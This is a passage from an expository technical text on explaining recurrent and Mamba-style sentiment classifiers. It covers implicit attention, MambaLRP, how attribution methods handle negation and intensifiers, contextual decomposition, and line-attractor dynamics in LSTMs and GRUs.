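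Another problem, identified in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020), is that the weights can themselves carry information to later layers. Suppose a network assigns a high weight to a comma in negative reviews and to a full stop in positive ones. The output layer can then predict the class from the punctuation mark that dominates the average, although neither mark expresses sentiment. Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut and offer it as one reason why attention sometimes highlights punctuation.

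*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful word scores would choose attention over methods designed to produce them, such as gradients, occlusion or LRP. There is no obvious reason to do so for an LSTM sentiment classifier. Attention weights require no extra computation, but a backward pass requires very little. The weights would also have to be combined with at least $w_c^{\top}h_t$ to show whether a word counts for or against a given class.

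### Unrolling a linear recurrence

Attention adds weights to a recurrent network. Some recurrent networks have implicit weights of their own, because their update is linear in the previous state. With a single number as the state, such a network has the form

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = o_t h_t$$

where $a_t$, $b_t$ and $o_t$ act like the forget, input and output gates. They may depend on the current input $x_t$ but not on the previous state. Starting from $h_0 = 0$ and substituting each state into the next gives

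$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= b_1 x_1\\
h_2 &= a_2 b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2\\
h_3 &= a_3 a_2 b_1 x_1 + a_3 b_2 x_2 + b_3 x_3
\end{aligned}
$$

Each step multiplies everything already in the state by the new $a_t$. The general result is

$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_{t,j}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = o_t\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t}a_k\Big)b_j$$

The output at each step $t$ is therefore a weighted sum of all inputs so far, with an explicit weight $\alpha_{t,j}$ for the input at step $j$. Cell decomposition has the same form, but it is incomplete for a standard LSTM because the gates and signal also depend on the previous hidden state.

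The two-word example meets the condition because its gates and signals depend only on the current word. If the signals are treated as the inputs, their weights in the final state are 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for "charming" and 0.9 for "tedious". Multiplying these by the signals, 0.5 and −0.8, gives 0.10 and −0.72, the same values as LRP with the signal-take-all rule. The weights add up to 1.10, so they are not shares of a whole. Like signal-take-all, the unrolled form gives "tedious" no credit for determining the factor of 0.25.

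Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, applied this derivation to Mamba, a network that computes its gates from a step size $\Delta_t$. For one entry of the state,

$$a_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \qquad b_t = \Delta_t B_t, \qquad o_t = C_t$$

where $A$ is a fixed negative number from training, and $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the current input. The step size is always positive. With $A = -1$, a step size of 0.1 preserves 90% of the old state and adds little of the new input, while a step size of 2 preserves only 14% and adds much more.

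The product of the $a_k$ simplifies to $e^{A(\Delta_{j+1}+\cdots+\Delta_t)}$, so a word's weight fades with the sum of the step sizes after it. A long stretch of words with tiny step sizes may cause less fading than one word with a large step size.

Unlike ordinary attention weights, these can be negative and don't add up to 1. There are also far more sets of them. A small image version of Mamba has 384 channels, each with one set of weights per state entry, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads per layer.

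To get one score per word, Ali and colleagues average the weights over the channels and multiply them by averaged gradients for the target class. They set negative results to zero, add an identity matrix for the connection that bypasses the layer, and multiply the matrices of all layers together. This method, Mamba-Attribution, can't show evidence against a class because it discards negative values. In tests that removed or restored words in IMDb reviews by relevance, it did about as well for a Mamba classifier as a related method did for BERT, though Ali and colleagues warn that the two networks' results are not directly comparable.

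### Including the rest of the layer

The weights $\alpha_{t,j}$ describe only the recurrence. A Mamba layer first passes its input through a short convolution, which mixes each word with a few earlier ones, and an activation function. It then multiplies the recurrence's output by a separate gate. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, include all of these parts by writing each one as a matrix. For one channel,

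$$y = G\,\hat{\alpha}\,Z\,M\,x$$

From right to left, $M$ is the convolution, $Z$ the activation, $\hat{\alpha}$ the matrix of weights from the recurrence, and $G$ the gate. The activation function is $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, so $\sigma(z)$ can be treated as a weight on $z$ and placed on the diagonal of $Z$. Multiplying the four matrices gives a single matrix of weights from every input to every output.

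The equation is exact for the text the network has just processed, but $G$, $\hat{\alpha}$ and $Z$ would change if the text changed, so the weights do not predict what happens when a word is removed. Above the first layer, the inputs $x_j$ also contain information from earlier words, as the hidden states of an LSTM do under ordinary attention. Zimerman and colleagues report that including the whole layer gave better explanations than using the recurrence alone, for both text and images.

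They derive similar matrices for other recurrent networks, including Griffin and RWKV. In RWKV, the weights on earlier words in each channel are proportional to

$$e^{\,k_j-(t-1-j)w}$$

where $k_j$ depends mainly on word $j$ and $w$ is a learned rate of decay. The current word gets a weight proportional to $e^{u+k_t}$, with $u$ also learned. RWKV divides these values by their sum, so they form a true weighted average until a gate rescales the result. The decay rate is the same for every text, whereas a single word in Mamba can clear the state.

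Some LSTM variants also belong to this family. xLSTM, a 2024 redesign, has two kinds of cell. Its mLSTM cell has a linear update that one can unroll, while its sLSTM cell feeds the previous hidden state back into the gates, as the original LSTM does.

### Restoring conservation in Mamba

An alternative to multiplying matrices across layers is to pass relevance backwards through them. *MambaLRP* starts from gradient times input and checks where the total relevance changes on the way down. It finds three places:

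- **The activation function.** For an input of 2, SiLU returns 1.76, but its slope times its input is 2.18. The difference comes from the slope of the sigmoid. The repair treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant.
- **The recurrence.** The numbers $a_t$, $b_t$ and $o_t$ depend on the input, so their gradients add relevance that is not part of the output. The repair treats all three numbers as constants.
- **The gate on the recurrence's output.** Ordinary gradients double the total relevance here, as they do at the gates of an LSTM. The repair treats half of the product as a constant.

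The first two repairs have the same effect as signal-take-all, and the third is the equal split. With these repairs and similar ones for the normalisation and convolution layers, gradient times input gives the LRP relevances, as it does for a suitably modified LSTM. On two-class SST reviews, these relevances added up to roughly the network's score, and biases accounted for most of the remaining gap. The sums from plain gradient times input were often far from the score.

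The paper compared methods by removing words in order of relevance and tracking the score of the predicted class. The results below are the area under the curve of this score when the least relevant words are removed first, minus the area when the most relevant are removed first. Higher values are better.

| Method | Mamba, 1.4 billion parameters | Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.106 | −0.043 |
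| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.626 | 0.341 |
| LRP without the Mamba-specific repairs | 0.961 | 0.820 |
| MambaLRP | 1.248 | 1.157 |

MambaLRP also came first on the paper's other text datasets and on images. Another test on SST left out one repair at a time, apparently in a smaller, 130-million-parameter network. The full method scored 1.978, compared with 1.943 without the repair to the activation function, 1.721 without the repair to the gate, and only 0.577 without the repair to the recurrence. As in Arras and colleagues' experiments with LSTMs, the largest benefit came from giving the gates inside the recurrence no relevance. The drawback is also the same: a word that erases earlier praise through a large step size gets no relevance for doing so inside the recurrence.

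The paper also used MambaLRP to examine how far back the 130-million-parameter network uses context when generating text. In 127 long documents of up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), most of the relevant tokens were among the last few, but others were spread throughout the text. When the network completed a sentence with the year an album came out, MambaLRP assigned relevance to earlier dates in the document. These results suggest that Mamba can use distant information, but they depend on MambaLRP identifying the relevant tokens correctly.

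*LaTIM* (2025) argues that neither MambaLRP nor the implicit attention weights directly separate each token's contribution. It rewrites the recurrence in Mamba and Mamba-2 to separate these contributions, and suggests that the approach could also work for mLSTM. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that research on explaining these networks is still sparse. Both that paper and *MambaLIFT* (2026) study networks for images rather than text.

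## Negation, intensifiers and contrasting clauses

The word "good" is praise, but in "not good" it forms part of a criticism, and there are two views on what relevance it should get. One is that the score should describe how the network used the word in this sentence, including the effect of "not". The other is that it should describe what the word contributes alone, with the joint effect of the two words, their interaction, listed separately.

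Methods can disagree about the same word, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a network's score for the class "positive" is 1.0 for "good", −0.2 for "not", −0.8 for "not good" and 0 for an empty text. The separate scores add up to 0.8, so the interaction between the two words, which is the phrase's score minus this sum, is −0.8 − 0.8 = −1.6. A method that scores each word on its own gives "good" 1.0. Shapley values assign half of the interaction to each word, so "good" gets 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. Occlusion compares "not good" with "not" and gives "good" −0.8 − (−0.2) = −0.6.

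Jin and colleagues use "not interesting" to illustrate the problem. Occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score, even though it is a word of praise, because the sentence becomes less negative without it. This score correctly measures the effect of removing the word.

### Who gets the interaction

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, show that many methods differ mainly in how they divide up interactions. They write the network's output as

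$$f(x) = f(b) + \sum_i \psi(i) + \sum_{|S|>1} J(S)$$

where $b$ is a baseline input such as all zeros. The independent effect $\psi(i)$ is the change in output when only word $i$ is present, and $J(S)$ is the interaction of a set of words $S$. For two words,

$$J(\{1,2\}) = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{word 1}) - f(\text{word 2}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

In the two-word example, the independent effects and the interaction are the same as under contextual decomposition (CD): 0.20, −0.72 and −0.10.

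Deng and colleagues prove that each of the fourteen methods they study scores a word by a weighted sum of such effects. Occlusion gives the whole of $J(S)$ to every word in $S$, so it counts an interaction among three words three times. Shapley values give each of the three words a third. Integrated gradients also counts each interaction once, but sometimes divides it unequally. It splits each term of the output's Taylor expansion in proportion to the variables' exponents, so a term with the square of one variable and the first power of another is divided two to one.

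The fourteen methods don't include CD or LRP with the signal-take-all rule, but the two-word example is simple enough to add them:

| Method | "charming" | "tedious" | Listed separately | Where the −0.10 goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0.10 | −0.72 | | all to "charming" |
| Occlusion | 0.10 | −0.82 | | to both words in full |
| CD | 0.20 | −0.72 | −0.10 | to neither word |
| Shapley values, zeroed words | 0.15 | −0.77 | | half to each |
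| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.14 | −0.76 | | about 0.06 and 0.04 |

With LRP, the reduction appears in the score of the word whose contribution was reduced. LRP's advantage here is that it needs no neutral value. If a missing word left the memory untouched instead of halving it, LRP would still give "charming" 0.10, but the CD scores, the Shapley values and the occlusion score of "tedious" would change.

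Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful division. A word should get all of its own independent effect, an interaction should be divided only among the words involved in it, and the shares of an interaction should add up to the whole. Occlusion violates the last principle, while Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy all three. But the principles don't determine how much of an interaction each word should get. In the two-word example, LRP also satisfies them, and so would a method that assigned the entire −0.10 to "tedious".

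The disagreement looks minor in this example because the interaction is small and "charming" stays positive throughout. With "not good", the interaction can be larger than the effect of "good" alone, so the choice of method can determine whether a heatmap shows "good" as positive or negative.

### Negators and intensifiers under LRP

In 2019, Arras and colleagues examined how LRP with the signal-take-all rule scores such phrases, using the bidirectional five-class LSTM that Li and colleagues had released. They built short phrases and kept only those the network classified as expected, so that misclassifications would not affect the averages.

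They started with the 50 words that the network scored as most clearly positive and the 50 it scored as most clearly negative. From published lists of 39 negators and 69 intensifiers, they kept the 8 negators and 29 intensifiers that the network scored as neutral on their own. They then combined the lists into phrases such as "never" plus a positive word. The table gives the average relevance of each word for the predicted class. "Not", "very", "good" and "bad" stand for any word of the same kind.

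| Phrase | Target class | Average relevance, in word order | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | negative | 2.5, −1.4 | 213 |
| "very good" | very positive | 1.1, 4.5 | 347 |
| "very bad" | very negative | 0.8, 4.3 | 173 |
| "not very good" | negative | 2.74, −0.34, −2.00 | 1,745 |

In "not good", LRP attributes the negative prediction to the negator. The word "good" has negative relevance for the class "negative", so LRP still treats it as positive, but the negator outweighs it. Since signal-take-all gives no relevance to gates, the negator's relevance of 2.5 must have reached it through the signals.

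Intensifiers get the same sign as the word they strengthen, but much less relevance. This doesn't prove that "very" matters little, because if "very" opens a gate that lets more of "good" into the memory, signal-take-all credits the extra amount to "good", and the 4.5 may include it. The averages don't show how much of the 4.5 is due to "very", because Arras and colleagues give no comparable figure for "good" alone. In "not very good", the intensifier again takes the sign of the positive word, as if "very good" were a single positive phrase that the negator had to offset.

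*Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* (2022) also found that intensifiers generally strengthen an adjective's polarity and "not" weakens it in other recurrent models trained on SST.

Because the phrases were selected, the table's averages describe how LRP explains composition when the network handles it correctly, which it often did not. The network classified 60% of all combinations of a negator and a positive word as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. Arras and colleagues then dropped the negators that produced a negative prediction in fewer than 40% of cases, leaving "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor". The row for "not good" therefore contains no phrase with the word "not". Intensifiers were even less reliable, moving only 29% of the positive words to "very positive" and 24% of the negative ones to "very negative".

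When Arras and colleagues put a negator in front of a negative word, the network classified 81% of the phrases as negative, 18% as very negative and only 1% as neutral. They explain that negation failed here because some combinations are rarer than others in the training data and in language generally. They left these phrases out of the heatmaps.

### A negator's sign depends on what follows

The results are less consistent in full sentences. In the 2017 heatmaps for the class "very negative", Arras and colleagues noticed that the sign of a negator's relevance depended on the words after it. "N't" and "not" had positive relevance before "worth", "surprises", "funny" and "good", where they turn praise into criticism, but negative relevance before "waste" and "horrible".

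Counting the negator as evidence against a negative rating makes sense for "not horrible", where it softens the criticism. In "Don't waste your money", however, "n't" is part of the criticism. The network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, but according to LRP it did so in spite of "n't". It seems to have treated "n't waste" like "not horrible". A few heatmaps are not enough to show that the network does this regularly, but one could test it by comparing its scores for "waste your money" and "don't waste your money".

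The sentence "it never fails to engage us" shows the opposite problem. Its correct label is "very positive", but the network predicted a negative class. With "very positive" as the target, LRP gave "fails" strongly negative relevance. In 2019 Arras and colleagues shortened the sentence to find out what had gone wrong:

| Text | Prediction |
|---|---|
| "engages us" | positive |
| "never engages us" | negative |
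| "fails to engage us" | negative |
| "it never fails to engage us" | negative |

The network can reverse praise that follows "never", and it treats "fails to engage" as criticism, but it doesn't reverse "fails" when "never" comes before it. Arras and colleagues suggest that the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed the negator. In the test on short phrases, however, the network reversed almost no negative words, so "fails" may be one example of a broader problem.

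In their other case, the network classified a review that strikes a film "off your must-see list" as very positive. It also classified "a must-see film" as very positive. Putting "neither" before that phrase made the prediction negative, but putting "never" there changed nothing, although "never" had reversed the prediction for "engages us". Whether the network recognises a negation seems to depend on the particular pair of words, and Arras and colleagues suspect a bias towards constructions that were common in training.

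Low relevance for "never" in the heatmap could mean either that the network ignored the word or that the word acted through the gates, which signal-take-all leaves out. The network still predicts negative sentiment for the shortened sentence "fails to engage us", which makes the first explanation much more likely.

### Phrases that disagree with the verdict

Murdoch and colleagues argue that a score should show what a phrase contributes by itself. In one Yelp review, the phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative, but the word "favorite" is strongly positive, with a weight in the 93rd percentile of a word-counting classifier. Gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients and cell decomposition all scored "favorite" as neutral or highly negative. Their own method, contextual decomposition (CD), gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one.

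The other methods are not necessarily wrong about this. Without "favorite", the phrase would no longer mean that the writer has stopped liking the place, so a negative occlusion score reasonably describes the word's effect in this context. But readers could not tell from the heatmap whether the network had learned that "favorite" is praise.

To find out how common the problem is, Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp reviews for phrases of up to five words that were strongly positive or negative and contained a part with the opposite sentiment. They used a classifier based on short word sequences to identify these phrases. They argue that an effective method should give the positive parts positive scores and the negative parts negative ones. For every method except CD, the scores of the positive and negative parts had almost the same distribution.

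They repeated the test on SST with much longer phrases, looking for reviews in which a phrase one third to two thirds the length of the review had the opposite label to the whole. One such review begins by calling the actress Robin Tunney easy to love and, after "but", criticizes her choice of roles. The network classified the review as negative, and CD was the only method to mark the opening as positive.

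Reviews with this structure are a natural test because the clause after "but" usually determines the overall sentiment. Socher and colleagues found that their network, which combines phrases along a sentence's grammatical tree, had learned to let that clause dominate. In 2015, Li and colleagues examined a similar sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", but they used the absolute value of the gradient, which cannot show that two clauses affect the prediction in opposite directions.

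Murdoch and colleagues measured the separation between positive and negative phrases with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. A value of 0.74 means that, at some cut-off, the share of negative phrases that fall below it is 74 percentage points higher than the share of positive phrases that do. A value of 0 means that the share of negative phrases is not higher at any cut-off.

| Method | Separation |
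|---|---|
| CD | 0.74 |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 |
| Occlusion (change in log probability) | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 |
| Cell decomposition | 0 |

Integrated gradients gave a negative score to 87% of the positive phrases, and cell decomposition tended to score negative phrases higher than positive ones. Murdoch and colleagues conclude that the older methods include information about the whole document in their word scores in unspecified ways. Analysis by Deng and colleagues suggests that this happens with integrated gradients because the method divides every interaction among the words involved. If joining the two clauses lowers the score, words in the positive clause receive part of the reduction.

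The comparison isn't entirely even, because CD scores phrases directly, whereas Murdoch and colleagues had to add up word scores for gradient times input, integrated gradients and cell decomposition. Gradient times input and occlusion came closest to CD, but they had been among the weakest methods when the same paper compared single-word scores with the weights of a word-counting classifier on SST. A method's rank on words is therefore a poor guide to its rank on phrases.

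### Extracting the negation itself

CD can also isolate the effect of a negator. Murdoch and colleagues searched the SST training set for phrases of fewer than ten words in which the first part contained a negator near its beginning and the second part had positive or negative sentiment. Their eleven negation words included "not", "n't", "lacks", "never" and "remotely". For each phrase, they subtracted the CD scores of the negator and the negated part from the score of the whole phrase. The resulting interaction should be positive for "isn't a bad film", because the phrase is more positive than its parts, and negative for "isn't very interesting".

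The two groups were clearly separate, and both lay near the edges of the distribution of interactions for all phrases of fewer than five words. Negation therefore produced some of the strongest interactions in the network. The interaction scores from occlusion overlapped noticeably around zero for the two groups, so occlusion would miss many negations. Murdoch and colleagues conclude that the LSTM had learned a mechanism for negation. Because the phrases came from the training set, the result doesn't show how well this mechanism works on new sentences.

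Murdoch and colleagues found positive interactions for phrases like "isn't a bad film", while Arras and colleagues found that negated criticism almost never changed the prediction. These findings seem to conflict, but the two groups studied different networks. Murdoch and colleagues' two-class LSTM classified 87.2% of SST reviews correctly, compared with 82.9% for the network of Li and colleagues, which Arras and colleagues used. The interaction measure is also more sensitive, because an interaction can be positive without being large enough to change the predicted class.

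Another result makes it more likely that the networks really differ. CD's $\beta_T$, the part of the final hidden state that comes from a phrase, is a vector, so one can look for phrases with similar vectors. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors over all occurrences of each two-word interaction. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull", "n't drag" and "never fails". Their LSTM apparently represented "never fails" as a negated criticism, which the other network did not do in "it never fails to engage us".

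### Is a phrase label the right standard?

Arras and colleagues warn that the tests Murdoch and colleagues used for CD may be misleading. The tests compare CD's phrase scores with human labels or a simple classifier's output, both of which depend only on the phrase, while the LSTM also uses the rest of the sentence.

They are right about the labels, because the SST raters saw each phrase without its sentence. A method meant to show how the network used a phrase in context could therefore be entirely faithful to the network and still disagree with the label. The separation of 0.33 for integrated gradients shows that its scores do not describe phrases in isolation, but it does not show that the scores misrepresent the network.

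The objection is weaker for CD itself, since CD is supposed to show what a phrase contributes alone, and a label given to the phrase alone matches that aim. It is weaker still for negation, because the label for "isn't a bad film" covers both the negator and the words it negates, so the phrase contains most of the context that matters. Arras and colleagues also used isolated phrases when they averaged LRP scores for "not good" and "very good".

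A more serious problem is that the labels record how readers judged each clause, not how the LSTM did, so the test penalises a faithful score for any clause that the LSTM misclassified. An LSTM with 87.2% accuracy probably classifies most long phrases correctly, so these cases alone are unlikely to explain the large gap between CD and cell decomposition. They could explain smaller gaps, such as the one between gradient times input and occlusion.

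The network's own output for the phrase alone would be a better standard for this purpose. It needs no human labels, and Arras and colleagues used a version of it when they selected phrases by the predicted class. But anyone who wants to know what a phrase contributes alone could run the network on it instead of using CD. In Jin and colleagues' comparison on an LSTM, this matched the human labels better than CD did. CD's distinctive claim is that it measures the phrase's contribution inside the actual sentence, after the output gates and the later words have acted on it. Neither phrase labels nor isolated runs can be used to test that claim.

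## How the hidden state accumulates sentiment

The methods described so far explain one text at a time. To find out how a network usually treats "not", researchers have to collect scores for hundreds of phrases and look for a pattern. Other research studies the network's update rule directly to describe how the hidden state changes in response to any word in any text. For sentiment classifiers, the main result is that the hidden state keeps a running balance of praise and criticism, which words such as "not" briefly disturb.

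### A single sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found an early sign that a network might store sentiment in a simple form without being trained to classify it. They trained a variant of the LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually the next character. They then fitted a simple classifier to the final values of the model's 4,096 memory cells and found that one cell held almost all the information about sentiment. A threshold on that cell alone classified 92.30% of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% when using all 4,096 cells.

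When Radford and colleagues fixed the cell's value at 1, the model generated favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at −1, the model generated unfavourable ones, though some still contained a sentence of praise.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* that most units have no such clear meaning. They therefore study the whole hidden state as a point in a space with one coordinate per unit. Sentiment can then lie along a direction that involves many units. A single sentiment unit would be the special case in which this direction coincides with one coordinate axis.

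### Fixed points and line attractors

Write the network's update as $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $h_t$ stands for everything the network carries from one word to the next. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that does not change when the input is zero:

$$h^* = F(h^*, 0)$$

A fixed point is stable if the state returns to it after a small push. With zero input, the one-unit network $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, used earlier to show how a gradient can vanish while a word still matters, has stable fixed points near 0.96 and −0.96. It also has an unstable fixed point at 0, and any push away from 0 sends the state toward one of the other two.

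Close to a fixed point, a linear approximation can replace the update. This step is known as linearisation:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J^{\text{rec}}\, \Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}}\, x_t$$

Here $\Delta h_t = h_t - h^*$ is the distance from the fixed point. The matrix $J^{\text{rec}}$ is the Jacobian of the new state with respect to the old one, and $J^{\text{inp}}$ is the Jacobian of the new state with respect to the word vector. Both are evaluated at the fixed point with zero input.

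An eigenvector of $J^{\text{rec}}$ is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. Its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor by which a push in that direction changes at each step, so a fraction $\lambda^k$ remains after $k$ steps. The time constant expresses the same thing in words of text:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\big|\ln|\lambda|\big|}$$

The time constant of an eigenvalue below 1 is the number of words after which a push to the hidden state has shrunk to 37% of its size. It is 1.4 words for an eigenvalue of 0.5, about 100 words for 0.99, and about 1,000 for 0.999.

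In the two-word example, a zeroed word halves the cell's value, so the eigenvalue is 0.5 and the only fixed point is a cell value of zero. If the forget gate were 1 for a zeroed word, the cell would keep whatever value it held, and every value would be a fixed point with an eigenvalue of 1. In a larger network, a continuous line of such points is a line attractor if the state returns to the line after being pushed off it. A network can use its position along the line to store a number, such as the balance of praise and criticism so far.

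### A line from negative to positive

Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for this structure in four kinds of recurrent network: the LSTM, the GRU, the plain recurrent network and a simpler gated design called the update gate RNN. They trained each kind to separate positive from negative texts in SST, in 50,000 IMDb reviews and in 500,000 Yelp reviews. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp.

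Across 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the trained network's hidden states, far fewer than in an untrained network. The state began near the middle of the space formed by these directions and moved gradually towards a positive or a negative end. Words such as "amazing" pushed it one way and words such as "horrible" the other, while neutral words usually had little effect.

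To find the fixed points, they took states that the network had visited and let an optimisation algorithm adjust each one to minimise

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of units. The value of $q$ measures how far the state moves in one step without input. States with $q$ below $10^{-8}$ counted as approximate fixed points, and the search found about 500 of them for each architecture. They lay along a nearly one-dimensional curve that ran in the same direction as the output weights, so moving along the curve changes the score.

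Linearising at these points gives the effect of a single word on the final state. If $k$ more words follow it, the effect is

$$\sum_{a} \lambda_a^{k}\; r_a \,\big(\ell_a^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} x_t\big)$$

with one term for each eigenvector $r_a$. The number in brackets, which uses the matching left eigenvector $\ell_a$, is the part of the word's immediate effect that goes in the direction $r_a$. The factor $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction of it that survives. Imagine a word that pushes the state by 1.0 in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5 and by 0.2 in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.999. Ten words later the larger push has shrunk to 0.001, while the smaller one is still 0.198.

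In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, the next two had time constants of about 100, and all the others faded faster. Reviews in this dataset average about 175 words, so by the end of an average review, 84% of the first word's effect on the hidden state would remain in the slowest direction and 17% in the next two. The slowest direction also ran along the line of fixed points. Positive and negative words pushed the hidden state opposite ways along this line, and neutral words barely moved it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the network essentially counts positive and negative words.

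This simplified account is accurate for single steps. Starting from the network's actual state, the linear approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10%. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. Maheswaranathan and colleagues infer that the linearised version fails because of accumulated error, not because linear systems are too weak for the task. However, the directly trained model learned its own weights, so its accuracy shows what the task requires but shows little about the LSTM.

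Nearly all combinations of network and dataset showed the same line, although a plain recurrent network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. The networks' accuracy makes this agreement less surprising. A word-counting classifier beat all four networks on IMDb, with 88.5%, and reached 79.7% on SST, where the best network was only half a point better. On these two datasets, the networks may well have been counting words too. The three gated networks clearly beat the classifier only on Yelp, scoring 95.1% to 95.8% against its 93.4%, and counting alone cannot explain that lead.

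### How "not" changes the words that follow

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. When they shuffled the words of each test review, the GRU's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, to near the level of word counting, so it must use word order.

The first experiment used an artificial language in which the right answer was known. Ordinary words like "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome" had values from −2 to 2. One modifier, like "extremely", doubled the value of the next word, and another, like "not", reversed the sign of the next four words' values. A network read random sequences of 50 words and learned to output the running total of their values after each word.

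The trained network had a line attractor, and ordinary words moved the state along it. "Extremely" and "not" pushed the state off the line, where the same word had a different effect on the score. For example, "good" moved the output by +1 from a point on the line, but by −1 from the point the state reached after "not". The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not", which is how long each word's effect was supposed to last.

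To first order, the effect of the next word $x$ on the output is

$$w^{\top} J^{\text{inp}}(h)\, x$$

where $w$ contains the output weights and $h$ is the state before the network reads $x$. Evaluating $J^{\text{inp}}$ at the state after the modifier reproduced the full network's response with about 92% accuracy. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part of the state that lay in one rapidly fading direction, "extremely" lost its effect on "bad". Removing a pair of directions did the same for "not".

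Real reviews don't come with a list of modifiers, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo took the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp data and measured how much $J^{\text{inp}}$ changed after the GRU read each one, starting from a point on the line. Most words changed it very little. Those with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as less obvious ones such as "two", "worst" and "poisoning".

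They then calculated how each modifier changed the effect of 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words:

$$w^{\top}\big[J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) - J^{\text{inp}}(h^*)\big]\, x$$

Here $h^{\text{mod}}$ is the state after the modifier and $h^*$ is the starting point on the line. The changes were close to zero for "the". "Extremely" made positive words more positive and negative words more negative, and "not" shifted both groups in the opposite direction.

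After "not" or "extremely", the state returned to the line within 5 to 10 words. Nearly all the variation among modifiers (96.2%) lay in a plane, with negators on one side and intensifiers on the other. Pushes within this plane faded with average time constants of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. The faster direction mattered more for "stars", whose meaning depends on the number just before it, as in "zero stars" and "five stars".

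When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed these directions and a third one from the hidden state after every word, the GRU still added up praise and criticism but no longer responded to modifiers. Its accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing three random directions made almost no difference.

An LSTM behaved very similarly, but the plain recurrent network hardly distinguished "awesome" from "not awesome", and shuffling did not reduce its accuracy.

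### Adding modifiers to a word count

If modifiers explain most of the GRU's advantage, adding them to a word-counting classifier should close most of the gap. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo gave each word its usual weight plus three extra weights. The extra weights take effect after a modifier and fade as more words follow:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\beta_t + \sum_{p=1}^{3} m_{p,t}\,\beta^{(p)}_t\Big)$$

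The usual weight of word $t$ is $\beta_t$, its extra weights are $\beta^{(p)}_t$, and $m_{p,t}$ is the remaining strength of any earlier modifiers. The model learned how strong 400 modifiers are and how quickly they fade.

Some versions also gave extra weight to the beginning and end of a review, because the GRU did so too. The GRU's initial state acted like an intensifier for the first words. The last words counted for more because a sentiment word's effect is large at first and then settles to a lower level over about 50 words. Both effects are small. Removing the emphasis at the beginning lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, and removing it at the end lowered accuracy by 0.05.

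| Model | Yelp accuracy | IMDb accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word counting | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With beginning and end effects | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| With modifiers | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With both | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the full model recovers about 90% of the GRU's lead over word counting. On IMDb, it beats the GRU but recovers only about 60% of the LSTM's lead. Similar accuracy is only indirect evidence that two classifiers work the same way, as with the phrase rules of Murdoch and Szlam. The interventions are stronger evidence for the mechanism because they changed the network itself.

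### More than two classes

One number is enough to choose between "positive" and "negative". *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) examines how many numbers a network tracks when there are more than two classes.

When the classes were unrelated categories, such as news topics, a network with $N$ classes tracked $N-1$ numbers. This is enough because the softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores, and $N-1$ of those differences determine the rest. With three classes, the fixed points formed an approximate triangle with one corner per class. With four, they formed a tetrahedron.

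Star ratings are different because they have an order. A GRU trained on five-star Yelp reviews used two dimensions, corresponding roughly to sentiment and intensity, which accounted for more than 98% of the variation in its hidden states. It could have used as few as one, a line from bad to good, or as many as four. Because it used two, "horrible" has a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counts as evidence for three stars, whereas on a single line "okay" could only leave the position unchanged.

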